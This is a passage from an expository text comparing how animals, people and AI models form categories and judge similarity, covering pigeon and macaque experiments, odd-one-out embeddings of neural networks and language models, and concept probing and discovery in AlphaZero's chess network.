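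A learner can transfer easily after rule-based training without having a rule. If it has only one system and has stopped paying attention to tilt, disks with unfamiliar tilts will cause it no trouble. Qadri, Ashby and colleagues (2018) found in *Testing Analogical Rule Transfer in Pigeons (Columba livia)* that pigeons also extended what they had learned to new disks after rule-based training, but not after information-integration training. Pigeons can apparently make some use of separate dimensions, even though this doesn't help them learn the rule-based task faster. Smith, Ashby and colleagues (2011) therefore seem to have gone too far in proposing, in *Pigeons’ Categorization May Be Exclusively Nonanalytic*, that pigeons only ever learn about whole stimuli.

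The evidence for two systems is stronger for people than for monkeys, because the feedback experiments tested people. Still, there is evidence that macaques search for rules in broadly the same way people do. In *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave both species a game with objects that varied in color, shape and pattern. Players earned a reward for choosing the object with a particular feature, such as the color red, and the rewarded feature changed without warning.

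People found each new rule in about six trials. Trained macaques took about 21, after a correction for the different standards set for the two species. A statistical model of their choices suggested that both species attended to individual features and often tested more than one at a time. The monkeys were slower partly because they followed the old rule for longer and made less use of negative feedback.

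### Color in people and shape in monkeys

People and macaques both favor single dimensions, but not necessarily the same ones. Fehring, Pascoe and colleagues (2022), in *Dimension of visual information interacts with working memory in monkeys and humans*, showed 34 people and two macaques a colored shape, which then disappeared. At least a second and a half later, several new items appeared, and the participants had to touch the one that matched. The items differed either only in color or only in shape, and the participants couldn't tell in advance which, so they had to remember both.

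People were faster and more accurate when they had to match by color, while both macaque monkeys did better when they had to match by shape. The two species saw the same 36 items, made from six colors and six shapes, and macaques have nearly the same cones as people. Both species therefore seem able to use both color and shape but give them different weights.

Two monkeys are a very small sample, although the same research group had earlier found the same difference with a card-sorting test. The preference may depend on the items. The six colors included red, green and blue, which people can easily tell apart. With six similar shades of blue, people would presumably have done better with shape.

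It isn't clear why the species differ. The early stages of vision may process shape more effectively in monkeys and color more effectively in people. This idea is supported by the finding that monkeys still preferred shape after damage to several parts of the prefrontal cortex, which helps direct attention. But longer delays slowed the monkeys more when they had to match by color than by shape. If the preference came only from the early stages of vision, the delay should not have affected it, so memory probably contributes too.

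### From striped disks to natural categories

The striped disks can show how readily a learner singles out one dimension, but not which categories an animal would form by itself, because the researchers choose the dimensions, set the border and reward the answers they want. Natural categories also tend to have many features that occur together. Smith and colleagues suggest that many of these categories resemble an information-integration task with many dimensions. If so, a pigeon may lose little by learning from an animal's whole appearance, and it avoids the kind of mistaken rule that nine of the 60 people followed.

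When categories have this family-resemblance structure, pigeons and people can learn them in similar ways. In one experiment, each category had a typical pattern of six colors, and most members matched at least five of them. Each category also had an exception that shared five colors with the other category's typical pattern. Early in training, both species put the exceptions in the wrong category, as they would if they were judging by overall similarity, but both later memorized them. People who sort freely, without feedback, often use a single feature instead, so category learning depends on the task as well as the species.

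Photographs are closer to natural categories than colored patterns or striped disks are. Soto and Wasserman review experiments in which pigeons learned to sort photographs of cars, chairs, flowers and people, and then sorted new photographs nearly as well. Pigeons learn more slowly when experimenters assign the same kinds of photographs to groups at random, so the members of a human category must look somewhat alike to them.

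These experiments began with human categories, so they don't show that pigeons would choose the same ones. But pigeons sometimes group photographs by these categories even when doing so doesn't help them get food. In one experiment, pigeons got food for pecking at some photographs from a category but never for pecking at others from the same category. At first they pecked at both sets equally, and only later learned to tell the individual photographs apart.

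## Everyday objects: how people and neural networks judge similarity

Pigeons can learn to sort photographs of chairs and cars, but only after an experimenter has decided which photographs go together. To find out which similarities a mind uses without such training, researchers need a task with no right answers. They often show three everyday objects and ask which is the odd one out. People can answer directly, and researchers can calculate an answer for almost any neural network, so they can analyze both sets of answers in the same way.

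### The odd-one-out task

To study how people judge similarity, researchers show them three objects and ask which two are most alike, without saying whether to go by color, use or anything else. *VICE* (2022), which describes one method of analyzing the answers, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. One answer means little, but a large number can determine a map of the objects. The main collection of these judgments uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the collection contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. These cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three.

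The third object matters because it changes the context. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine. Suppose the four objects have these made-up scores on three dimensions:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
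| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |

To get the similarity S of two objects, multiply their scores on each dimension and add up the products. The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, and neither has any similarity to the table. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j when the third object is k is

e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k))

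The probability of pairing the tomato with the milk is e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 79%, so the table is usually the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, with a similarity of 2 to the tomato and 3 to the milk, people should pair the milk with the wine 58% of the time and with the tomato only 21% of the time. The similarity of tomato and milk is still 2, but the milk and wine are more similar. A change of context can therefore change people's choices even if they give every dimension the same weight as before.

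Fitting an embedding reverses this calculation. A computer starts by giving each object random scores on, say, 150 dimensions, works out how probable those scores make the answers people gave, and adjusts the scores to make those answers more probable. Two restrictions make the result easier to interpret. Scores can't be negative, so one dimension can't cancel out another. The procedure also favors scores of zero, because most objects have only a few notable properties. It then removes dimensions on which hardly any object has a clear score.

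The final number of dimensions depends partly on the method. The model mentioned earlier has 68, but *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) refers to a published fit of the THINGS judgments with 66. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists short names for a set of 66, including "food-related", "animal-related", "metallic or artificial", "tubular", "red" and "feminine (stereotypical)". Any animal with suitable eyes could have the "tubular" dimension, but the "feminine (stereotypical)" dimension requires some knowledge of human society.

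### The same choices for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tested a neural network on the same odd-one-out task as people. They chose VGG-16, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, because researchers often use it as a model of human vision. VGG-16 can't follow instructions, so they recorded the 4,096 numbers in its second-to-last layer for each photograph. For each of 20 million triplets, they found the two photographs with the most similar numbers and counted the third as the odd one out. They used 13 photographs of each THINGS object, and then fitted an embedding to the results as they had for people.

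The human judgments gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70. Two raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They classified each dimension as semantic (about what the objects are or are for), visual (like roundness or greenness), a mixture of both, or unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks also leaned more toward visual dimensions than people did. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

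Even dimensions that looked alike often differed in which objects scored high or low on them. The best-matching pairs had correlations of up to 0.80. One of the network's dimensions, like one of the human dimensions, seemed to be about animals, but some photographs of animals scored very low on it, while cages, wire mesh and various natural objects scored high. Another seemed to be about string but also included objects that were not string-like, possibly because they were thin and curvy.

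Mahner and colleagues found this mismatch only when they looked for photographs that scored high on a human dimension and low on its counterpart in the network, or the reverse. They had already used the usual methods of interpreting a network, mapping which parts of a photograph raised its score on a dimension, generating new pictures with very high scores, and changing the color, shape or background of existing ones. The results of all three methods largely supported the names that people had given the dimensions.

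Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions affected the choices by removing them one at a time and recalculating the answers to a sample of 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual and mixed ones for the network. People and the network still often agreed on the odd one out. For example, a person might pair a lemon with a lime because both are fruit, while a network might pair them because both are small and rounded. They might disagree about a lemon-shaped soap, which looks like a lemon but isn't a fruit.

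Both embeddings contained semantic and visual dimensions, so much of the difference was in how much weight each type got. The difference may also depend on which stage of human thought the task measures. People choosing an odd one out have already recognized the objects and can use what they know about them. Mahner and colleagues point out that the rapid process of recognizing objects may also rely mainly on appearance. If so, VGG-16 could resemble that process more closely than it resembles people's considered judgments.

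### Patterns that people can't interpret or don't notice

A larger comparison suggests that some dimensions in image networks mean nothing to people. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced each of 162 image models to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the others. They then showed online participants the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions.

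The participants couldn't interpret 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. About 80% of the most widely shared dimensions were at least partly semantic. The less shared dimensions still contributed about as much to a model's similarity judgments as the shared ones did.

A dimension that people can't interpret may combine several familiar properties rather than represent a concept they lack. This could happen because the method gives every model exactly 50 dimensions. The top photographs for such a dimension would look like a random collection. The participants also agreed only moderately about which label a dimension should get.

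Earlier research provides more direct evidence that networks can use patterns people overlook. By the mid-2010s, researchers knew they could make a network mistake a dog for a cat by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Many regarded these altered photographs, called adversarial examples, as evidence of a malfunction. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network was responding to real patterns in photographs.

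In their main experiment, the researchers started with ordinary labeled photographs. They picked a new label for each one at random, altered the photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it that label, and then replaced the old label with the new one. A picture that any person would see as a dog might now be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures labeled unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. Only the slight alterations connected the training pictures with their new labels, so the network must have learned patterns from them that also occur in ordinary photographs with the same labels.

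Later work limited this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are malfunctions. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels. This suggests that the patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than general features of cats and dogs.

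People are slightly sensitive to such patterns too. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, also in 2023, showed people two copies of a picture, each altered slightly toward a different category, and asked, for example, which copy looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered toward "cat" somewhat more often than chance. People may therefore detect some of these patterns but give them almost no weight.

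### Newer models and training on human judgments

Networks that learn from text as well as pictures have more opportunity to pick up human dimensions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Du and colleagues, who used people's and two models' odd-one-out judgments about the THINGS objects. ChatGPT-3.5 worked only with text, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 could also process images. The researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each set of judgments. The models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret. The models' embeddings closely matched the human one and also corresponded to activity in parts of the human brain that respond selectively to faces or places.

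Both models are now several generations old, but they were already much closer to people than VGG-16 would suggest. This is weak evidence that the dimensions come from the objects themselves, because language models learn from text in which people constantly mention what things are for and what they go with, whereas VGG-16 learned from photographs and category labels.

Text also leaves out some of what people see. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, a language model trained only on text, on the THINGS triplets. The model agreed with people's choices 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people disagree with one another enough that no model could exceed about 68%. The model did worst on triplets where people had relied mainly on color or texture.

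Rocks are a useful test for models that can process images, because similarity between rocks depends less on their everyday uses. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), several models rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into a map with eight dimensions, the same number as an existing map based on human ratings. They then rotated and stretched the models' maps to fit the human one as closely as possible.

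GPT-4o's map correlated with the human dimensions at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for how red or green a rock looked. When the map had ten dimensions instead of eight, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's judgments apparently did reflect this difference, but the eight-dimensional map had not captured it well. Part of the increase may be an effect of the method, because extra dimensions also make it easier to fit one map to another.

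Sanders and colleagues also used the maps in an exemplar model of categorization to predict the mistakes people made while learning to sort 120 rocks into ten geological categories. Maps based on ratings from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's answers better than the map based on people's own ratings. This may be because the models' ratings were more consistent. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human map contained a lot of random error.

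Researchers can also train a network to judge similarity as people do. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one model to predict the THINGS judgments. They then used it to generate human-like judgments about a much larger collection of photographs, and trained other networks on those judgments.

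This worked well even for networks that had started far from human judgments. On triplets that required broad distinctions, the network that had done worst went from about 35% agreement with people, barely better than guessing, to 68.6%. All the retrained networks agreed with people on these triplets more often than people agreed with each other, which was a reported 62% of the time.

A network can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if it doesn't understand them better than they understand one another. Suppose 70% of people choose the car as the odd one out and 30% choose the suit. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A network that always gives the most common answer agrees with 70% of people.

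The retraining shows that a network's design can allow it to weight dimensions much as people do. But because the network was trained to match human judgments, the result leaves open whether a network would arrive at those weights without that training.

### Category boundaries and typicality in language models

A mind can agree with people about which things are birds but disagree about which birds are typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined both questions in more than 40 language models. They used three classic sets of human ratings from the 1970s, two of them by Rosch, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, birds and clothing.

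The test of category boundaries used k-means, a standard procedure, to divide each model's embeddings of the items into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical groups), the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or beat some models 100 times its size.

This broad agreement is probably real, since every model did better than chance, but its size is less certain. The paper reports an average score of about 0.45 for the models' first layer, which holds one fixed embedding for each word or piece of a word. Yet its detailed table of first-layer scores, which covers most of the language models, has no score above 0.3.

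To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close the embedding of an item such as "robin" was to that of its category name, "bird". If a model's embeddings reflect typicality as people see it, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For some of the models, the table shows the correlation between closeness in first-layer embeddings and people's typicality ratings.

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
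|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP's text component | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The most capable models don't get the highest scores. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, can't hold a conversation and gives each word a single embedding based on the words that tend to appear near it. Llama 3.1 70B can answer detailed questions about birds and probably contains at least as much information about them, but that information may not yet be present in its first layer, which feeds dozens of later ones. The Llama models also split each item into 2.2 pieces on average, and averaging the embeddings of those pieces can obscure the meaning of the whole word.

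Later layers didn't clearly match human typicality judgments any better. When Shani and colleagues used the layer that best separated the human categories, the correlations with typicality were generally even weaker. But a layer that separates birds from furniture well may not be the best one for finding differences between birds. A single distance may also be a poor measure of typicality when people judge typicality by an ideal, as the Itza' Maya did with jaguars.

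Xu and colleagues got better results with a different kind of embedding. Because a word such as "bat" has several meanings, they gave the model definitions instead. Each prompt contained a series of definitions, each followed by the right word, and ended with a definition whose word was missing. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it supplied the missing word. With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B supplied the exact word 89% of the time.

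These embeddings assigned THINGS objects to their human categories with 91% accuracy, compared with 78% for an older kind of fixed word embedding. They also captured many differences within categories, predicting how people rate a category's members on a feature, such as the speed of animals. The correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 category-feature pairs, and the median was 0.82.

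Xu and colleagues did not report a test of typicality, and a model could represent the size and speed of every bird without representing how typical each one is. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models capture category boundaries but lose nearly all the detail within them. They add that a model may not use these representations when it produces ordinary text, so the embeddings show what information a model can assemble but not how much it relies on that information.

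### Whether language models compress more than people

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress information more aggressively than people do. They gave each way of dividing the items a score with two parts, where lower is better:

complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the center of its group in the model's similarity space. In the main comparison, β was 1. The groups k-means found in the models' embeddings always scored better than the human categories. The researchers suggest that people accept less efficient categories because these preserve details that help with flexible reasoning.

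However, the comparison favors the models. It measures spread on the model's map, and k-means is designed to minimize that spread. The human categories are measured on the same map, even though it wasn't made from human judgments.

In the fruit bowl example, suppose a cook puts the lemon with the lime and leaves the tennis ball by itself. On the original map of yellowness and sourness, this grouping has a spread of 6.2, while putting the lemon with the ball gives 10.8. If a network's map counts yellowness three times, the cook's grouping has a spread of 54 and the other only 12. Both groupings are equally complex, since each has one pair and one single object. The cook's grouping now seems inefficient, but only because the measurement uses the network's weights instead of the cook's.

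A fairer test would also score both sets of categories on a map based on human similarity judgments. The information-bottleneck study of color names used such a map and found that human vocabularies were close to the best possible. The compression result therefore shows only that human categories don't follow the most compact groups in a language model's embeddings, and those categories may still be efficient for people.

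### Objects and grid cells in abstract puzzles

Embeddings reveal similarities that a mind might never state. Researchers can also ask a mind to state a rule and look at the concepts the rule uses. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 visual puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

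The people in the study saw the grids as pictures. In the main comparison, three AI models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received them as tables in which each color was a number from 0 to 9. People got 73% of the puzzles right. With a moderate amount of reasoning and the ability to run code, o3 got 76% right, Gemini 60% and Claude 55%.

The models' rules differed from the intended ones more than you would guess from the scores. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and return the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

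Beger and colleagues then compared the words in the rules that accompanied correct answers. People were considerably more likely than the models to use words for objects, such as "shape", "line" or "square", while the models were more likely to use words for parts of the grid, such as "cell", "row" or "value". The researchers chose the two lists of words after reading the rules, so they call this analysis preliminary.

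They also judged whether each rule captured the intended idea. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that missed the intended idea or didn't fit the examples, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's.

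The format of the puzzles probably explains part of the difference. The models received numbers where people saw colors, and numbers have an order that colors lack, so only the models could base a rule on that order. The table format also makes rows and cells obvious, while the solver has to put objects together from neighboring numbers.

When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy fell sharply, and o3 got 29% of the puzzles right. But it stated the intended rule for 40% of them, so it sometimes found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Nobody has tested whether people who got the puzzles as tables of numbers would also write rules about cells and values.

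## Chess: concepts AlphaZero learned without human games

Networks trained on people's photographs, labels or text may have taken their human-like categories from that material. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became stronger at chess than the best human players without seeing any human games. Its network started with random connection strengths and improved only by playing against itself, so if it shares chess concepts with people, it did not copy them.

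People still gave AlphaZero the rules and an input format that marks where each kind of piece stands, so it didn't have to discover that bishops and knights are different kinds of piece. But human players had to work out that a queen is worth more than a rook, and that a king with no pawns around it is in danger, because the rules don't include either idea.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore many continuations and pick a move. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and how the games ended. The main part of the network has 20 layers, and each layer represents a position as 16,384 numbers.

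### Human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for familiar chess concepts in those numbers. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple rule gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complex one scores how freely the pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program whose programmers had built human chess knowledge into its formulas. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

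They tested each concept with a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the activity in one layer:

predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's numbers, the w's are weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and checked the predictions on other positions. They did this for every layer, and for versions of the network saved at many points during training.

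A probe measures how accessible information is in the network. It can't show that the network added information, because the position already determines whether a king is in check. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph whose pixels have been scrambled, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. They therefore compared each result with probes of the raw input and the untrained network.

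Probes of the trained network predicted many of the concepts accurately, though not perfectly. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. Within the network, accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then leveled off. The later layers may select a move or compute features that were not on the researchers' list.

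The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), compares the network with human judgment more directly. The researchers predicted the network's estimate of a game's result from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights for the pieces had settled close to the values that human players use, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. People and AlphaZero reached these values separately, so the values probably reflect the game itself.

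The order of learning also made sense to a human expert. The total value of the pieces and control of space began to predict the network's estimate at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000, and became much more important from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, Kramnik had studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of what pieces were worth, and that the version from 32,000 steps had a solid one. The later version won all 100 of their games. Kramnik thought the main improvements after that were in king safety.

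None of this shows that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose its moves. For example, probes could read imbalance, one of Stockfish's scores, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer of the network's main part, and imbalance had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation, and they did not alter the network's activity to test whether it uses the concepts.

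The probes also can't detect concepts that aren't on the list. When the researchers broke the network's activity into recurring patterns without using a list, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some of the overlap with human concepts was temporary. The match with Stockfish's threat score improved early in training but declined as AlphaZero got stronger.

### More than one way to learn the game

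AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, while the range in recorded human games widened over the centuries. The untrained network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, or 4.32 bits of uncertainty. By the end of training, this had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone started by moving the king's pawn two squares, so the uncertainty was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. Part of the contrast may arise because the human records cover many fairly expert players but no complete beginners, whereas AlphaZero's records include its first random games.

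Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of 86% or more, and the other two gave the other reply at least 89%. The networks had the same design and rules, and differed only in their random starting point and the games that followed from it. When two options are equally good, a strong preference for one can be an accident of learning, much like the choices of the students who each used a different feature to sort the same cartoon animals.

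### Finding concepts that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that only the machine has. An earlier version of the study circulated in 2023. It distinguishes concepts represented by both people and machines, only by people, and only by machines. McGrath's probes could detect only the shared concepts because they started from a list of human concepts.

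Schut and colleagues cite move 37, from a game of Go, as an example of something only a machine knew. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, surprising both Lee and the commentators. A single surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, since a program can also find a strong move by calculating further ahead than people do. The researchers therefore looked for patterns that applied to many positions.

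The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so its expected score against the other was about 61%. Their disagreements should involve something AlphaZero learned late.

For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with worse ones that it had considered. They looked for a list of weights, or concept vector, that gave positions on the chosen line higher scores than positions on the rejected lines. As with the probes, a score is a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. Here is a made-up example with a layer of only three numbers:

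| Comparison | Position on the chosen line | Position on the rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 2, 7 | 3, 2, 9 |
| Second | 4, 1, 6 | 1, 1, 5 |

The weights (1, 0, 0) work for both comparisons, giving 5 against 3 and 4 against 1. The weights (0, 0, −1) work for the first, giving −7 against −9, but fail for the second, giving −6 against −5. Each extra comparison rules out more candidates. From the rest, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring minus signs, which tends to set most weights to zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the first score must be lower than the second instead of higher.

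Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could help another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained this "student" on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. Students learned faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

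The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

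### A quiet move in the middle of an attack

In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, Black's king is exposed on f8 (columns are labeled a to h and rows 1 to 8). White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack, and most players would continue with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board, around columns a to d.

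This plan looks wrong because it takes pressure off the king and is slow enough to give Black time to respond. But according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

In a position illustrating another concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, although the detour seems to achieve little. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White is better in this line only because Black's pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

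Strong human players already know how to regroup pieces, provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but AlphaZero does these things at unusual times and in unusual combinations. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, in these examples AlphaZero may be giving different weights to dimensions people already use, rather than using dimensions people lack.

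The researchers could not fully explain why the positions for one concept belong together. These include the bishop puzzle and another puzzle in which White eventually sacrifices a pawn near its own king. Both plans put long-term gains ahead of material, but so do many other chess plans. The researchers found links between this concept and the familiar ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links only narrow down its meaning and do not define it.

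### What four grandmasters learned

To find out whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The player then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles went together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

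| Player | Before studying AlphaZero's choices | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the bishop maneuver concept, one player went from zero correct answers out of four to two.

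Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error seems too small. If eight scores rose, three stayed the same, two fell and the total gain was 11, the standard error would be at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that minimum, but this calculation treats concepts tested on the same player as independent. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up.

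Practice could also explain part of the improvement. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might learn to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. The researchers consider this less likely for world champions, who routinely look for unusual ideas. The study didn't test this explanation with a control group that studied AlphaZero's choices in unrelated positions.

The experiment with student networks did include such a comparison, and its results suggest that some of the learning was general. Students trained on positions selected for one concept also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved more than students trained on random positions did. The selected positions may have been good training material for chess as a whole. If the same is true for people, the grandmasters could have improved without learning the particular concepts.

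### Whether the concepts are really new to people

The novelty filter may treat an idea as new to humans even though players already understand it, because the filter represents human knowledge by positions from grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them. A player might understand an idea but avoid it because it is hard to carry out with little time on the clock. Schut and colleagues note that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero trains to play as well as possible.

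The same problem affects the researchers' broader evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. In one late layer, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions across positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 across positions from human games. AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more directions, but an extra direction need not correspond to a useful chess idea.

The players' comments are better evidence that the concepts were unfamiliar. One comment called an idea "something new", and another called a move "not natural". The players' low initial scores also show that AlphaZero's choices weren't obvious to some of the world's best players. Still, a move can surprise a player who already knows the idea behind it from other positions.

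The method could also miss some of AlphaZero's concepts. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in a layer, so that a weighted sum of the layer's numbers can measure it. Suppose one number is high when White is attacking, another is high when the center is closed, and a plan works when exactly one of them is high. No weighted sum of the two numbers can pick out this pattern, which is the same as "citrus or yellow, but not both" in the fruit bowl. The method would miss the concept unless a later layer combined them into a number that did pick it out. The method also looks for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several.

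The teachability filter biases the sample of surviving concepts towards ideas that a weaker network can learn from a few examples. Those ideas are probably easier for people too, and the filter leaves out distinctions that may be hard to teach. It removed 97.6% of the concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the requirement that the student start with little grasp of the concept. Because of that requirement, and because the student was a network rather than a person, the figure doesn't estimate how many concepts people could never learn.

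Other researchers can't repeat the study on AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary. They could try the method on Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design. If the method produced similar concepts there, they would be less likely to be accidents of one training run, as AlphaZero's preferred replies in the Ruy Lopez are.

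## Language models: internal distinctions that may lack a human word

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from text that people wrote, so they should pick up many human concepts. Researchers have found plenty of them inside the models, some in an unfamiliar form. A few researchers also suspect that models use distinctions that people have no concept for.

### Weekdays on a circle

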